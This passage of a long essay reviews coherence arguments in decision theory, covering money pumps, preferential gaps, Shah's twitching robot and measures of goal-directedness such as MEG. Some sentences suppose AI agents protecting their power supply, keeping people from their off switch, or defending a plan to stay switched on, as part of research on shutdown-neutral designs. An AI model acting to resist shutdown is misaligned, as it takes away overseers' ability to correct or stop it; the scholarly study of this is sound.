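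Gustafsson therefore uses a pump that works on people with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep A for $20 and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B without charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She again reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer and take C, so at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice now is therefore between B and paying $20 to keep A. She pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Enough rounds of this kind can cost her more than a million dollars, provided that small changes in money don't affect her preferences. She could escape by revising her preferences, but Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, which was meant to show that something was wrong with them.

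This is a strong case against preferences that go in circles, but expected utility requires much more. Imagine a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. He can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent within each pair. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. His preferences break transitivity without containing a cycle of the dean's kind. Gustafsson has further money pumps for transitivity and independence, but they work only on agents whose preferences are already complete, so most of the coherence argument depends on completeness.

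### Preferential gaps

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, according to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). Completeness can seem too obvious to need defending, because someone who has to choose between two things and prefers neither seems to be indifferent between them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers with an example. A woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, just as adding an eleventh dollar bill to one of two pots of ten would make her prefer that pot. But she may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. She then has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which means that she prefers neither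 and that slightly improving one need not create a preference.

A person who has to choose between two options will pick one, but this doesn't show that she was indifferent between them. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences can easily overlook this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises them for generally making people choose between two alternatives without letting them answer that the two can't be compared.

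An agent with gaps in its preferences can still be modelled mathematically. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. The agent prefers X to Y only when all of them rank X above Y. For example, one utility function might give the egg 10 and the album 5, another might give the egg 5 and the album 10, and both might add 1 for a dollar. Both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, but they disagree about whether the egg, with or without the dollar, is better than the album.

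Choosing between gambles is harder. Suppose one gamble gives the woman the egg and a dollar if a coin lands heads, and the album and a dollar if it lands tails. A second gamble on the same toss gives her just the album on heads and just the egg on tails. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses two principles that conflict in this case. Under Stochastic Dominance, she must prefer the first gamble, because it gives her the same chances of things she likes better. Under Statewise Maximality, she need not, because however the coin lands, the second gamble won't leave her with something she likes less than what the first would have given her. Both utility functions above rank the gambles as Stochastic Dominance requires, giving the first an expected utility of 8.5 and the second 7.5.

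### A money pump for gaps, and a way out

If gaps led to sure losses, the coherence argument could still succeed. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump for gaps, and Gustafsson analyses it. The woman prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A⁻), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. She starts with A, and a trader offers her B for it. If she accepts, he then offers her A⁻ for B. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and lose a dollar for nothing.

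But she doesn't have to make both, whereas the candidate's preferences compelled her to pay the dean. Thornley proposes a policy that rules out a loss: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Once the woman has given up the egg with the dollar, she can't take the egg alone under this policy, so she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she loses nothing by her own standards.

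Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the policy did require this of an agent that has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent likes Z even less than Y, so Z is also worse than X. An agent with foresight would have seen that both options were worse than X, and would have taken X.

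In 2023 Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem shows that an agent must act as an expected utility maximiser or else risk a sure loss. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses, and the Dutch book arguments that do are about beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that rain and no rain each have a probability of 0.6 will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, so she spends £1.20 to get back £1. This shows that her probabilities are wrong, but it places no limit on how much she likes or dislikes rain.

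The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. However, the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

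One commenter replied that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. He argued that transitivity follows because a trader can charge the agent a penny for each step around a cycle. Where the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction he likes, since the agent has no grounds to object. Thornley answered that the pennies rule out only cycles, and that an agent following his policy does object to some of the swaps. The commenter countered that the theorem also doesn't apply to a rock if we say it has no preferences. He wanted an example of something powerful that steers the future, has gaps in its preferences and never chooses a dominated policy. Thornley suggested imagining an agent as powerful as one likes, with the preferences in Chang's example, but he didn't describe how it would behave across a range of situations.

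Another critic thought Thornley was using the word "theorem" unfairly, since every theorem has assumptions. The critic also proved a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no trader can profit by taking it through a series of moves that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would need compensation to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof. But an agent that can price every move already has complete preferences, and the critic agreed that completeness was the doubtful assumption. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier writers had misled their readers.

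### Whether past refusals should matter

Gustafsson's deeper objection is that Thornley's kind of policy makes an agent's choices depend on options it no longer has. When the woman holds the album and the trader offers her the egg, she can no longer get the egg with the dollar. Gustafsson regards that lost option as a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect her choice. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

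Under this principle, nothing is wrong with the second swap, so any mistake must be in the first. Gustafsson argues that the woman should not give up the egg with the dollar, because doing so can't lead to anything she prefers and might lead to something worse. This precaution protects her from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson also describes a longer pump that exploits the precaution.

In this version she starts with the egg and $2, and her gap is wide enough that no sum up to $2 closes it. The trader makes up to four offers, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one:

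1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap everything for the album and $1.
4. Swap everything for the album alone.

If she refuses all four offers, she leaves with the egg and the full $2. At the fourth offer, she could rationally accept or refuse. So refusing the third might leave her with the album alone, and can't get her anything she prefers to the album with $1, which she could have had by accepting. Following the precaution, she accepts. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, and again she could rationally choose either. So refusing the first offer might leave her with the egg alone, and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg with $1. She therefore accepts the first offer, paying $1 to keep an egg she already had.

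Thornley's policy blocks this reasoning at the end. If the woman has refused the album with a dollar, she won't accept the album without it, so refusing the third offer leaves her with the egg and $2. She also won't accept the second offer after refusing the first. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the egg with $2 or the album with $1, and she considers neither worse than the egg with $1. Thornley later stated a broader version, the Caprice Rule, which also forbids her to accept the first offer. Under this rule, an agent should not follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to one. It may choose freely among the rest.

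Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to stick to one's plans when one doesn't prefer to abandon them would block his argument for completeness, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about abandoning such a plan. Many philosophers disagree with him about what rationality requires. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that it doesn't require completeness, and therefore doesn't require full transitivity, but only that no chain of preferences leads back to its start with a strict preference along the way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists ask only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the gaps without contradiction.

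Gustafsson's objection seems less important for predicting what machines will do than for the theory of rationality. A programmer can give a machine a list of the options it has refused. The machine will then keep its dollar, even if a philosopher judges that it is honouring sunk costs. To save the coherence argument, one would have to show that capable agents will ignore the options they have turned down, even when remembering them doesn't interfere with anything they care about.

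### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

Another argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would want to fill them. Wentworth once defended agents with such gaps, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to a more complete set.

Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any exchange. When the two disagree about which of two options is better, the pair has a preferential gap between those options.

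| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy in exchange, and the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2.

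Now suppose they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes. They still eat anchovy half the time, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences over the three are complete. If one offer is more common than the other, Wentworth and Lorell have the friends give up their vetoes with probabilities chosen so that the amount of anchovy stays the same and both still gain.

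Thornley replied that the veto causes the problem, not the gaps in the pair's preferences. A pair that follows the Caprice Rule and foresees that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will not end up with mushroom, even without a contract. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can treat uncertain offers as lotteries and apply the same rule. If an agent doesn't know that it missed something better, the loss won't prompt it to change its preferences.

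If we apply the rule to whole plans, it forbids the friends to refuse both offers, because accepting both is better for each of them. It allows them to accept only the anchovy, which suits David, only the pepperoni, which suits John, or both. Whichever plan they follow, though, an observer could describe them as having complete preferences. Another commenter suspected that an agent following the Caprice Rule would complete its preferences anyway, one arbitrary choice at a time.

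Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, examined both issues with formal proofs. He adapted a choice rule of Bradley's for agents that face a series of decisions. The agent may follow any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless another currently acceptable plan strictly dominated it earlier. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. The proofs cover both agents that look ahead to the plan they like best and agents that reason backwards from their own later choices. The rule never makes either kind of agent choose against its preferences.

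He then asked how far the gaps close over time, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that they don't close at all if the agent knows the full range of decisions it may face. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict that it will eat hay, but it was free to choose either and still doesn't prefer hay. Some gaps can close when options turn up that the agent had never considered. But if the options fall into n classes, such that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes, there will always be at least n options between which it can still choose arbitrarily, however many decisions it faces.

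Wentworth was not persuaded that this is the right way to count. An agent that picks a plan at the start and keeps to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley wants to use gaps to design an AI that won't spend resources to influence whether people shut it down. An AI that picked "stay switched on" at random in the first second and then defended that plan would be no use to him. Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent offered an egg, an egg with a dollar, or an album may take the album today and the egg with a dollar tomorrow, which a fixed preference for the album wouldn't explain. He added that Thornley's design has further requirements to stop the AI from interfering with its off switch.

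As an answer to the claim that gaps must cost an agent something, Petersen's proofs seem to me decisive within their assumptions.

They don't show that such agents are common or easy to build. Some commenters claim, more modestly, that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences there is a similarly powerful one without them, and that the one without gaps is usually simpler. Thornley concedes that people who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it well, might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. But he denies that an agent that starts out with gaps will come under pressure to lose them.

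### Why avoiding exploitation may not be worth the trouble

Adam Bales, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave, but he thinks the coherence argument fails anyway.

He begins with continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would choose B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Someone could get this agent to pay a penny to avoid even a one in a billion chance of C. Gustafsson finds this nearly as bad as exploitation. But the agent does avoid a risk in return for its penny, and Bales can imagine a capable AI behaving like this, for example if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

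Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. A pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. People who exploit others mostly use lies, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against those. An agent might gain more from learning how the stock market works than from making its preferences satisfy the axioms.

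Satisfying the axioms has drawbacks. Exact maximisation takes an impractical amount of computation, and an AI with cyclic preferences might have reason to keep the cycle when it designs a successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle has to lack one of these preferences. A successor that instead preferred A to C would give up resources to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

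Successful organisations seem to live with the risk. Imagine a company board that decides by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Z | X | Y |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a board of three, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Alice and Carol choose Y over Z, and Bob and Carol choose Z over X. The board's preferences form the same kind of cycle as those of the candidate in the dean's office, though each member's are consistent. Many company boards still vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because few people are in a position to money-pump them, or because voting has advantages that make up for the inconsistency. Bales adds that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, and so has more preferences to keep consistent.

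Even if the argument succeeded, we could predict very little from its conclusion alone, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales infers that a useful prediction requires some knowledge of what an AI is likely to value, which might come from studying how developers train current systems.

Bales still thinks the coherence argument has some merit. Pressure to be competent probably pushes AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, above all in situations they meet often or where people are likely to exploit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites him for the view that becoming a full expected utility maximiser has limited benefits and considerable drawbacks. Bales recommends using the utility model alongside others, such as game theory and less formal ideas of goal-directedness. He suggests that whether an AI fits the utility model may matter less than whether it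 pursues goals in some broader sense, and what those goals are.

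## Telling goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour

To tell whether an AI pursues goals in Bales's broader sense, we need to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. The utility model alone can't do this, because every possible pattern of behaviour fits some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) based an objection on this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, and any measure of goal-directedness has to overcome it.

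### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose a robot's motors follow a long list of random numbers, so that it lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Shah defines a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets 1 at every step, and no other policy could get more, so it perfectly maximises U. It also maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the whole history that the twitching produces and 0 to every other history. We can construct such functions just as easily for a stone or a laptop.

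If a run can end early, the utility in the step-by-step version must stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise, departing from the policy could score higher than following it. For example, if constant twitching wears the robot out after 10 steps but a single rest would let it last for 20, resting once would score 19 and constant twitching only 10.

The robot maximises U, but it isn't trying to do anything. If someone ties down its arm, it doesn't try to get free. By contrast, a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply and keep people away from its off switch.

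The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule out the twitching robot. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who watches a system follow one path sees no lotteries. Shah points out that in a world without chance, the axioms require only transitive preferences, and the observer can always put the actual history at the top of a transitive ranking.

Shah was attacking the step from the coherence argument to the conclusion that a superintelligent agent will seek power and endanger people. The twitching robot fits the utility model but endangers nobody. To reach Shah's target conclusion, one must also assume that the agent cares about fairly ordinary outcomes. Shah accepted that people might well build such agents, but he treated this as a separate argument based on what people are likely to do rather than on what rationality requires.

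### Simple goals and conflicting preferences

One reply is that the construction works but gives a bad model of the robot. A short program could predict the twitches by printing the list of numbers. A program that predicted them from U would have to model the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and look up which ones U ranks highest. It would contain the same list, encoded in U, along with much else, and its predictions would be no better. Saying that the robot wanted to do whatever it did doesn't explain the twitches either. A chess program, by contrast, is much easier to predict by asking what a good player would do to win than by tracing the code by hand. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the simplest way to predict it is to assume that it has a goal, and this is usually the case only if the goal is simple.

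Shah agreed that this captures something about how people use the word "goal", but he didn't think it could support an argument about danger. He argued that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet have no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. The defender of the reply answered that a mouse is also goal-directed and harmless, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser one has to imagine to predict the system.

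Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, defends more of the original argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. Grace argues that this only means that no behaviour's probability falls to zero, and that pressure towards coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more common than others.

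Grace also argues that behaviour can look coherent when the preferences behind it are not. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while in the other car one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car moves, so the same utility function fits both, but we expect only the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. An AI might be in a similar position. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wanted to save money and get a good membership, and weighed the two inconsistently, then both it and its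 makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so have more effect on the world. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards such changes is, and notes that humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

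Shah replied in a comment on Grace's post that she had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He thinks her argument works if an agent cares about fairly simple things, but then she has already assumed some goal-directedness. He denies that principles of rationality alone can show that an intelligent system must care about anything, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly (having some drive towards something at least some of the time) and having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). They agreed that weak goals probably create some pressure towards strong ones, though how much is unknown, and that the step from intelligence to weak goals needs a separate argument. Grace set out both positions in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and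 Shah approved the summary.

Yudkowsky has since objected that preferences like the robot's don't matter in practice, because developers grade systems by outcomes during training, which would remove any preference for running in circles. That is plausible for systems trained to get results, but it is a claim about training, which is the premise that Shah said was missing.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was less satisfied with the agreement. Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but she suggests these tend to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This comes close to defining preferences by behaviour again, so Ngo thought that Shah's problem returned. He compared expected utility to the health points in computer games, which fall when a character is hurt and mean death at zero. Doctors might find a similar number useful for deciding whom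 to treat first, but they couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Similarly, he thinks utility may be a useful summary of what an agent does but a poor guide to how its goals work internally.

### The intentional stance

Long before this debate, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard for when talk of goals is justified. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's composition. From the design stance, we assume that its parts do what a designer or evolution made them for, as when we set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

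Dennett holds that we are justified in using the intentional stance when it lets us predict a system more accurately or with much less effort. In his view, a system we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and goals, whatever its internal workings. This criterion excludes the twitching robot, because crediting it with a goal doesn't help us predict its next twitch.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the go program AlphaGo. One of AlphaGo's neural networks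 can choose strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. By this standard, a system can be goal-directed without planning.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A device is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent is something that chooses actions to reach a goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half, and then watches what the system does:

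P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. M_d is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

In their test case, a triangle moves around a grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. If it is a device, it responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. With four possible last moves and six things that can be in front of it, a device can face 24 situations. A rule picks one of the four moves for each situation, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or almost 300 trillion.

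Suppose the triangle has just moved right. The red balloon is six cells further on, and the other balloons are all behind the triangle. The triangle makes six more moves to the right and reaches the red balloon. We can apply Orseau and colleagues' formulas to this case.

If the triangle is an agent, the probability that it wants the red balloon is 1/4. We don't know how often it makes mistakes, but if every error rate is equally likely, an agent that wants the red balloon makes six correct moves in a row with probability 1/7. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1/28 that an agent has this goal and makes these moves. The other three goals add almost nothing to the total probability that an agent makes these moves.

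If the triangle is a device, we know nothing in advance about its rule, so the first move to the right has a probability of 1/4. Each repetition in the same situation makes the next one more likely, so the first five moves together have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56. At the sixth move, the balloon is directly in front of the triangle, which is a new situation. The probability of that move is therefore 1/4 again, and the probability of all six moves is 1/224.

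The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 8/9. If it kept circling the room along the walls instead, it would repeat the same few responses on every lap, and a goal of reaching one of the balloons would not explain its route. Orseau and colleagues' method classes things that behave this way as devices. They also built a version in which an agent can switch goals, because people often change their minds halfway to a destination. In this version, something still counts as an agent as long as it rarely switches.

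Orseau and colleagues call this a relative definition of agency in their subtitle, and whether something counts as an agent does depend on choices the observer makes beforehand. Suppose the observer considers every computable device and gives shorter descriptions more weight. These devices include a planning program with a goal attached, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planning program to the description. If the observer also penalises devices for long computations, but doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. This is sensible, but the observer could choose a different penalty.

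### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Agents and Devices* gives the probability that a system is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is. They also start from Dennett, and define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises that function.

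MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. They begin with a causal model, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. S is the side the cheese is on, left or right with equal probability. D is the direction the mouse goes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse can see where the cheese is, and arrows run from both S and D to T. The model doesn't yet include a goal. To test whether the mouse wants the cheese, they treat D as a decision and add a utility U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

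Next they need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. They don't want to assume that it is good at getting cheese, because a clumsy mouse can have the same goal as an expert. They therefore consider every level of expected utility that a mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the highest entropy avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. When there is a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

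π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here π_β(d | s) is the probability of going in direction d when the cheese is on side s, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that choice, and the sum covers every available direction d′. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β increases, the mouse goes in the better direction more reliably, and at infinity it always does. When β is negative, the mouse favours the worse direction. In this example, going towards the cheese has a utility of 1 and going away has a utility of −1, so the probability of going towards it is e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

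The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of the mouse's actual policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where E_π is the average over what the mouse really does, n is the number of directions it can choose from, and the logarithms are natural. The first logarithm scores a prediction. It is 0 if the model gave the mouse's move a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. The second logarithm is the score for guessing at random. MEG is therefore the amount by which the best cheese-seeking model beats a random guess.

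MacDermott and colleagues work this out for a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8:

1. The best prediction comes from the policy that also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires e^2β = 4, so β = log 2.
2. The mouse makes the move with a predicted probability of 0.8 four times in five, and the move with a predicted probability of 0.2 otherwise. The average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
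3. Guessing at random scores log(1/2) = −0.69.
4. The difference is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

Overestimating how often the mouse goes towards the cheese makes the prediction worse. A policy that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9 has an average score of −0.54, and one that always goes towards it gets an infinite penalty the first time the mouse goes the wrong way. The table gives the results for some other mice.

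| Probability of going towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | log 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −log 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, that record is about 47 times as probable under the best cheese-seeking model as under random choice. If it goes towards the cheese in all 20, the ratio is about a million.

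A mouse that always turns left gets a MEG of 0, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. It goes towards the cheese half the time and away from it half the time, so supposing that it cares about cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues deal with Shah's construction by scoring behaviour only against utilities that depend on chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaving out the mouse's movements. If they allowed utilities that depend on movements, the mouse would get the maximum score for wanting to turn left, and so would the twitching robot for wanting to twitch.

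### Properties of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove three propositions about MEG. The first is that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Fixing β at 1 instead of fitting it would give the prediction for a mouse that always gets the cheese a score of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the utilities doubled, although both sets of utilities describe the same preferences. Because MEG fits β, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

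We can multiply a utility function by −1, which turns a preference for cheese into an aversion to it. A mouse that always flees from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it, the same as a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and that consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. We could instead give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. This seems better for most practical purposes, since an evaluator would want to know whether a system was protecting people or attacking them.

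The second proposition shows that the score is at least 0, which a random policy gets, and at most log n for a single decision with n options. The maxima add up over several decisions, so two left-or-right choices allow a score of up to 1.39. Scores from tasks of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one.

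According to the third proposition, a system scores 0 for any utility that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them chooses uniformly among the available actions. The best model therefore predicts the system's decisions no better than random guessing.

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the policies π_β with a softened version of value iteration. If they don't know a system's goal, they search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They tried both methods in a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes blows it a square too far towards the cliff. When they made the agent choose something other than its best move 90 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent,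 its score for the reward function fell from 2.4 to almost 0.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best utility function a neural network could find stayed between 32 and 36. An agent with four acceptable squares heads for the nearest ones, so it looks as if it wants only those. For the one-square goal, the search found a function that scored 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8. The search can therefore miss the best explanation, and MacDermott and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

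They also prove a result about instrumental goals. If the mouse can affect how full its stomach is only by getting the cheese, its score for the cheese must be at least as high as its score for a full stomach. This helps an evaluator, because an agent with a goal for next week will also score as goal-directed towards some state of affairs tomorrow. But it also means that an evaluator can't tell from a high score whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.

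### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They test MEG with variations on the mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MEG is too permissive and makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But by the third proposition, every policy in a corridor without cheese scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but does not count against MEG, because 0 is the bottom of the scale, where all behaviours should be if the mouse's movements provide no evidence about what it wants.

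A hungry mouse that searches an empty maze for cheese seems to have a goal, like the salmon whose stream has dried up, but MEG can't detect it. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may be due to a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goal-directedness. One would have to put cheese in the maze to find out whether the mouse wants it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone, and concede that the third proposition may cover it. They suggest that measures that first estimate a system's capabilities would help in such cases. They are less sure about a mouse near a black hole, which will swallow it whichever way it goes. They say the answer depends on how one draws the model and on what "affecting the utility" means. The proposition applies only if the model has no path of arrows from the mouse's decision to the utility, and someone might draw one. But by the same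 reasoning as in the proof, the score is 0 if every policy has the same expected utility, whatever arrows the diagram contains. To get a higher score, one would have to measure something the mouse can influence, such as how long it takes to fall in.

None of the three propositions answers the objection about how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the corridor, "get the cheese" and "get the yellow thing" have the same score. The cliff experiment has the same ambiguity, since an agent with four goal squares scored higher when it was described as wanting only the nearest ones. MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and they think it would be pointless to score a language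 model against the text it outputs. An experimenter can rule out some descriptions by changing the environment, for example by adding a lemon, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as they do when we try to work out what another person wants.

The last variation has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and respond to what the other does. If each mouse's decision affects the other's, the arrows form a loop, and the kind of causal model that MEG requires can't contain loops. Each mouse may also have to reason about the other, for example to decide whether a rival that walks away from the cheese is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

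The propositions don't cover this either, though the problem may be smaller than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, we can give every move its own place in the diagram, and the loop disappears. We can also treat one mouse's habits as part of the other's environment and calculate a score for each. This would probably predict mice that have settled into a routine well enough, but it would work badly for mice that keep adapting to each other. AI systems that deal with people and other AI systems may well be more like the latter.

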